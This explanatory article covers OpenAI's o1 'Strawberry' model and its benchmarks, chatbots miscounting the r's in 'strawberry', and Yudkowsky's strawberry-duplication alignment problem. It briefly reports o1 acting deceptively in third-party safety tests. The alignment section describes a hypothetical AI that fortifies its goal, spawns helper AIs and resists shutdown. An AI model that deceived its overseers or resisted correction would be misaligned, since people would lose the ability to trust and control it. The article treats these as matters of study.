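ARC Prize published its own results the next day. Each of its ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the public set, o1-preview scored 21.2%, against 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable training in long reasoning. Each puzzle took o1-preview 4.2 minutes and Claude 0.3. On a partly private set, o1-preview scored 18% and Claude 14%.

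ARC Prize argued that o1 had learned to reuse kinds of reasoning that appeared in its training, and would struggle with problems that required a new kind. It concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. That looked less convincing by December, when OpenAI announced that o3, o1's successor, had scored 87.5%. But o3 needed about $3,000 of compute per puzzle, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, so ARC Prize's complaint about efficiency held up better than its explanation of o1's limits.

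Writing did not improve the way mathematics did. OpenAI showed people pairs of unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o and asked which they preferred. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks, including personal writing. This fits Brown's account, since people can't check an essay the way they can check a Sudoku.

The results on invented facts were mixed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% wrongly, while o1-preview answered 42% correctly and 44% wrongly. These figures imply that o1-preview gave fewer wrong answers mostly because it declined to answer about 14% of the questions, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o.

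On a set of ambiguous questions designed to detect social bias, where the right answer was "unknown", o1-preview was correct 63% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. OpenAI acknowledged anecdotal reports that the o1 models hallucinated more than their predecessors, and testers warned that o1-preview's detailed answers could make its errors more convincing.

Thompson describes how outside safety testers found that o1 sometimes behaved deceptively to pursue a goal when they told it to put that goal above everything else.

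The full o1 added image input in December, but Understanding AI's *Embers of autoregression in the latest o1 model* found it not much better than GPT-4o at understanding images.

### The earlier claims

The table compares the main claims made before the release with what happened. "Late" means OpenAI delivered what was claimed, but not with o1-preview.

| Claim | Where it came from | Verdict | What happened |
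|---|---|---|---|
| Better mathematics | Reuters and The Information | Borne out | o1-preview scored 44.6% on AIME, GPT-4o 9.3% |
| A score above 90% on MATH | Reuters | Borne out | The full o1 scored 94.8%; o1-preview scored 85.5% |
| Training similar to STaR | Reuters | Partly borne out | The model learned from its own reasoning, but the recipe is secret |
| Autonomous web research | Reuters | Late | Deep research came out on 2 February 2025 |
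| A computer-using agent | Reuters | Late | Operator came out on 23 January 2025 |
| Training data for Orion | The Information | Partly borne out | Orion became GPT-4.5; OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 supplied data |
| No hallucinations | A quote in The Information, as some readers took it | False | o1-preview still invented facts and sources |
| GPT-5 in August 2024 | @iruletheworldmo | False | OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 |
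| AGI in August 2024 | @iruletheworldmo | False | o1 was strong in some subjects and weak in others |

The press was much more accurate than the anonymous account. Reuters and The Information described a model that reasoned well about mathematics and took longer to answer, and OpenAI released such a model within weeks of The Information's report. The MATH claim deserves slightly less credit than it gets in the table, because Reuters could not confirm that the high-scoring model was Strawberry.

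The two claims that came true late were from the internal document that Reuters had seen, and OpenAI kept the names used there. Deep research, which browses the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations, ran on a version of o3. Operator, which clicked and typed in a web browser, used a model called Computer-Using Agent. OpenAI combined the two products as ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Reuters was right about the project's direction, but readers who expected both abilities from the first Strawberry model were disappointed.

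Strawberry was supposed to help train Orion, a larger model that OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. In February 2025 Altman called Orion the company's last model without a chain of thought. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on data from smaller models, but didn't name them. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July, less than five months after the launch. By then it had released o3 and was about to build reasoning into GPT-5, so Strawberry had turned out to matter more than Orion.

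The rumour that GPT-5 would launch on 15 August was false. However, according to Thompson, Altman told an audience at the University of Michigan on the day of o1's release that OpenAI had considered calling the model GPT-5. The company decided against it because o1 worked differently and was good at different things.

On AGI, Lightman told Sequoia Capital that o1 was already better than he was at competition mathematics but worse at software engineering, his job.

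### Brown and the Riemann hypothesis

On launch day Brown wrote that o1 "thinks for seconds" but that OpenAI wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. He said this would cost more, but that people might gladly pay for a new cancer drug, better batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x × log x, so the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

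o1 was nowhere near this. The mathematician Terence Tao tried it that month and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. It could reach a correct solution with many hints, but it didn't come up with the key ideas. Lightman said that a model might need to think for a thousand years to solve some of the great open problems.

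OpenAI did extend the thinking time. In July 2025 a team that included Brown reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a general-purpose reasoning model, as Scientific American reported. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the result to an increase in thinking time from seconds to hours.

In September 2026 OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. After about 88 hours the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which Willison estimates would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The run did not settle the Riemann hypothesis, which was also on the list.

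On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof itself.

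Claude did much more for Alpöge than o1 had done for Tao. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a promising starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But Alpöge worked with Claude repeatedly over months, rather than leaving it to think for a few weeks and return with an answer, according to the Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

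It is hard to say how much o1's method contributed to the proof. Claude is not a successor to o1, although Anthropic's models have also been able to reason at length before answering since February 2025. Lean would suit training for this kind of reasoning, because it can check proofs without human help. However, neither the certification nor Alpöge's quoted remarks explain how Anthropic trained this version of Claude or how much computation it used.

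The mathematics has a clearer link to OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026, related to the work of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Alpöge describes his own proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov.

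## Two other strawberries in AI discussion

While reporters were writing about Strawberry, many people were asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry". There are three, but in 2024 chatbots often answered two. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects examples from that August. The journalist Kit Eaton spelled the word out for ChatGPT and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that Eaton had "cleverly split up the word" and that there were still only two. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot could accept the correct number and then give the wrong one again later in the same conversation.

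### Tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number, so the model doesn't receive the text letter by letter. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developers start with single characters, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merge that pair into a new token, and repeat until they have as many tokens as they want.

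GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". GPT-4o's tokenizer treats the word as a single token when it follows a space, so the model receives the number 101830, which contains no information about spelling. To count the r's, a model must have learned during training that "str" has one, "aw" none and "berry" two, or that token 101830 has three.

Predicting tokens instead of single letters saves computation. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short answer that takes 25 predictions letter by letter but only 6 with GPT-4o's tokens. The paper also contains a miscount. It lists the pieces of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's, which adds up to four instead of three.

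Models can usually spell common words, because their training text contains plenty of evidence about spelling. The difficulty comes when a model gives the number straight away. It does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, and has to recall the spelling and do the counting within that limit. If it spells the word out first, it can write something like this:

s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y

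The model can now read each letter in the text, and each new total depends only on the previous total and the next letter. Even GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, reached three when a user told it to write one letter per line and keep a running count, although it put the first tally next to the "a" instead of the first "r".

### Whether tokens are the whole explanation

The popular explanation was that chatbots miscount because they can't see letters. Xu and Ma (2024) tested this in *LLM The Genius Paradox* by asking nine models how many times a letter from each of 500 English words occurred in that word. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time. The other models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%, and most of them did much better on grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek V2, for example, solved 70.6% of those problems but got 27.2% of the letter counts right.

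Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters in some tests, and in another they forced the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens. Neither change consistently improved the results, and some models did worse. They concluded that tokenization was not the cause of the errors.

That conclusion is too strong, because the models had learned from ordinary tokens and had rarely encountered whole words as strings of single-letter tokens. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained on letters from the start would do, but it does show that giving a model the individual letters isn't enough. When Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy approached 100% with the usual tokenizer.

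They tested two other explanations. One was that models lack experience with text written as separate letters, but the models could judge whether a film review was positive when it was spelled out that way. The other was that words with many different letters are harder. Accuracy depended on length instead, and fell once words reached about ten letters, the length of "strawberry".

Conde and colleagues tested whether extra training could fix the problem. They had GPT-4o count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it was wrong on 15.25% of them. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small, separate set of 7,790 words with the correct counts. Its error rate on the original type of question fell to 0.74%. They repeated the experiment with the letters a and m.

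| Model | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. This can't be all it learned, since training on r also nearly eliminated its mistakes with m. But the same training barely helped with a, so the model had not learned to count letters in general. Xu and Ma found a similar limit when they fine-tuned the open model Llama 3 on letter counts. Its score rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but it became worse at counting the total number of letters in a word.

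Neither fine-tuning GPT-4o nor asking it to reason first changed its tokenizer, so tokens make letter-counting harder but not impossible. The models most likely failed because they had only patchy knowledge of which letters each token contained, and answered without working through them.

A commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* offered another explanation. People who ask about the r's in "strawberry" normally want to know whether "berry" has one or two, so "two" is the helpful answer, and a model trained on human writing would learn to give it. This might contribute to the mistake with this word, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT counted seven r's in another commenter's random string, which had six, or why it kept answering "two" after Eaton had spelled out the word.

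### o1, later models and the famous word

o1 reasons before it answers, which is what helped GPT-4o in Xu and Ma's tests. Conde and colleagues write that o1 can solve the problem, and a commenter on Language Log reported in December 2024 that it had counted the r's correctly. Neither gives an error rate over many words.

By then GPT-4o could often answer the question too, but not reliably. The linguist Mark Liberman reported on Language Log that it now counted three r's in "strawberry". A commenter found that the answer depended on the wording, and that "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still produced "two". Liberman also asked ChatGPT for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It listed counts word by word, got several wrong, and gave a total of 56, although its counts added up to 55. The correct number is 50. When he asked again, it gave the right total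 and a short program that worked.

Current models can generally reason first or run such a program, and either should be enough for a ten-letter word, but they still have to do one or the other. GPT-5 probably miscounted the b's in "blueberry" because ChatGPT answered questions that looked easy without much reasoning.

The word "strawberry" has become a poor test because thousands of people have posted the question with the answer, so a newer model may have memorised it. Some people suspected that OpenAI had programmed in the right answer, though Liberman found that GPT-4o had also improved on other single words. A better test uses many unfamiliar words, asks about several letters and words the question in more than one way.

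### Whether the code name came from the test

OpenAI's Noam Brown denied that the company had named Strawberry after the question its chatbot kept getting wrong. In a statement Willison quotes, he said OpenAI had picked a random word and that "as far as we know it was a complete coincidence". This is compatible with Lightman's story about the box of strawberries. The dates also give Brown some support, since Reuters saw the name in an internal document in May 2024, and the question seems to have become a craze only that summer.

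OpenAI made use of the coincidence in its launch post for o1, which includes a code-breaking problem whose decoded message is "There are three r's in strawberry". Each pair of letters in the code stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "OY" gives T, because O is the 15th letter, Y the 25th and T the 20th. OpenAI was joking about the test rather than demonstrating it, since o1 had to decode the sentence but didn't have to count the r's.

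### Yudkowsky's strawberry problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky used strawberries in an older discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His challenge is to get a very capable AI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else of consequence.

Yudkowsky was already using strawberries as an example in April 2016, but for a simpler problem. *Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks how to tell an AI to "give me a strawberry" and have it understand that a plastic one won't do. It explicitly leaves out side effects. The earliest published version of the duplication problem appears to be in his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*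 (2018). He introduced the problem with "The way I sometimes put it", so he had probably used it before.

Copying a strawberry cell by cell is clearly physically possible, but nobody knows how to do it, so the AI would need great ability to invent the new biotechnology required. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares writes that if the AI duplicates a strawberry and doesn't pursue some other goal, its developers have managed to direct it at the goal they chose. If it then does nothing else, he adds, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits and lets people correct it or shut it down.

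To do nothing else, the AI must limit side effects while it works and stop when it has finished. This is difficult. Suppose developers give an AI a score of 1 if the strawberries are on the plate and 0 if they are not. Its expected score is then the probability that they are there, so a plan with a 99.99% chance of success beats one with a 99.9% chance, regardless of its effects on the rest of the world. Yudkowsky told Harris that such an AI might build fortresses around the strawberries, create other superintelligent AIs to help, or prevent anyone from shutting it down. It would never have a reason to stop, because it could always make success slightly more certain.

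The obvious remedy is to subtract something for side effects:

score = P(success) − λ × impact

Here λ is a number that sets how much side effects count. Someone must still define "impact" so that it covers the fortress and the new AIs without ruling out the laboratory work. The AI must also adopt this score as its goal, and Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods could ensure this. He compared these methods to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who want many other things.

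Soares describes how the problem could go unnoticed. A company trains an AI in video games, where it follows instructions and lets certain characters switch it off. The AI then becomes much more capable in the real world. Its skills carry over because the same ways of thinking are useful nearly everywhere, but its willingness to be switched off does not.

Yudkowsky chose a task with no moral content, copying a strawberry, to show that the main difficulty of alignment isn't deciding what is good. He thought the task still contained "90% of the work, if not 99%", although people often imagine that alignment means teaching a machine ethics or finding the right wording for a rule. Soares likewise thinks that aiming a very capable AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it.

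The task also resembles what MIRI researchers wanted from the first very powerful AIs. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes systems that carry out limited, short-term jobs for their users instead of making long-term plans. Such a system could ask its users about unclear instructions, and would need only limited time, space and effort. Soares wanted to use a system like this to end the period of greatest danger from AI, and leave the deeper questions about humanity's future for later.

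### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that "nothing else" has no clear meaning. An AI can't make a strawberry without using matter and electricity, and inventing new biotechnology would change the world at least a little. Defenders reply that the AI may use whatever people put in a room, or even a football stadium, as long as it doesn't steer events outside. This is clear enough for a person judging the result, who would easily notice if the AI had conquered the planet. It doesn't give a programmer a definition of impact, but the problem was partly meant to expose that gap.

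Yudkowsky's 2018 wording partly avoids the objection, because he asked only for the strawberries "without destroying the whole damned universe". Soares's 2022 version contains the stricter demand to do nothing else.

One critic proposed a more practical test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. The reply was that this test requires too little ability. A person could steer the robot by remote control and easily see if something was going wrong, whereas the strawberry problem is about an AI whose work people can't follow.

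Another objection is that an AI might fail the test because it has good values. Roughly 155,000 people die every day. A system capable of inventing the necessary biotechnology could probably save some of them, but its orders would be to make two strawberries and stop, so an AI that cared about people might refuse. The objection is right, and it means the problem tests whether people can control an AI, not whether the AI is benevolent. Soares answers that giving the first such AI a full account of human values would be prohibitively difficult, particularly under time pressure, so its developers should start with something limited.

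The most serious objection is that the task may be harder than useful ones. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we know of, and none cares only about copying one strawberry. Many care about dogs, so one critic expected it to be much easier to build an AI that wants there to be lots of dogs. The critic also doubted that training could produce a mind that pursues a goal brilliantly and then stops after achieving it once. A mind trained to make one strawberry would probably want to make another. If the objection is right, failure at the strawberry problem wouldn't show that people can't build safe and useful AI.

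A defender replied that the task seemed about as hard as the actions that might protect the world from dangerous AI, and hard in the same way. The defender did not demonstrate this, and it is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's estimate that the strawberry task involves nearly all of the work.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky more directly. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope thinks that aligning an AI to duplicate a strawberry isn't that hard in principle. He also expects AI systems to be fairly similar to humans, since they learn mostly from human writing. That similarity would make them less alien than Yudkowsky fears, but if the critic with the dogs is right, it would also make it harder to produce a mind devoted to a single strawberry.

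The ability requirement is also open to some doubt. One commenter sketched a way to make the strawberries through ordinary research. Scientists would start from genetically identical plant tissue, grow the fruit without the parent plant, and use light to control when and where cells divide. The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Another objected that tiny differences between the two fruits would keep growing, so the scientists would have to correct them continually. If patient experiment is enough, the task requires a smaller leap in intelligence than Yudkowsky assumed, though an AI that did a century of such work quickly would still be very powerful.

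### How to tell which strawberry is meant

The surrounding words usually settle it.

| If the text mentions | "Strawberry" probably means |
|---|---|
| Q*, Orion, o1, Altman's garden, or strawberry emojis on X in August 2024 | OpenAI's project |
| r's, spelling, counting or tokens | The letter-counting test |
| A plate, cells, duplication, corrigibility or "strawberry-aligned" AI | Yudkowsky's problem |

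The public learned OpenAI's code name on 12 July 2024, so an alignment discussion from before then almost certainly refers to Yudkowsky's problem. Articles from August and September 2024 need more careful reading, because many joke about whether Strawberry will be able to count the r's in its own name.
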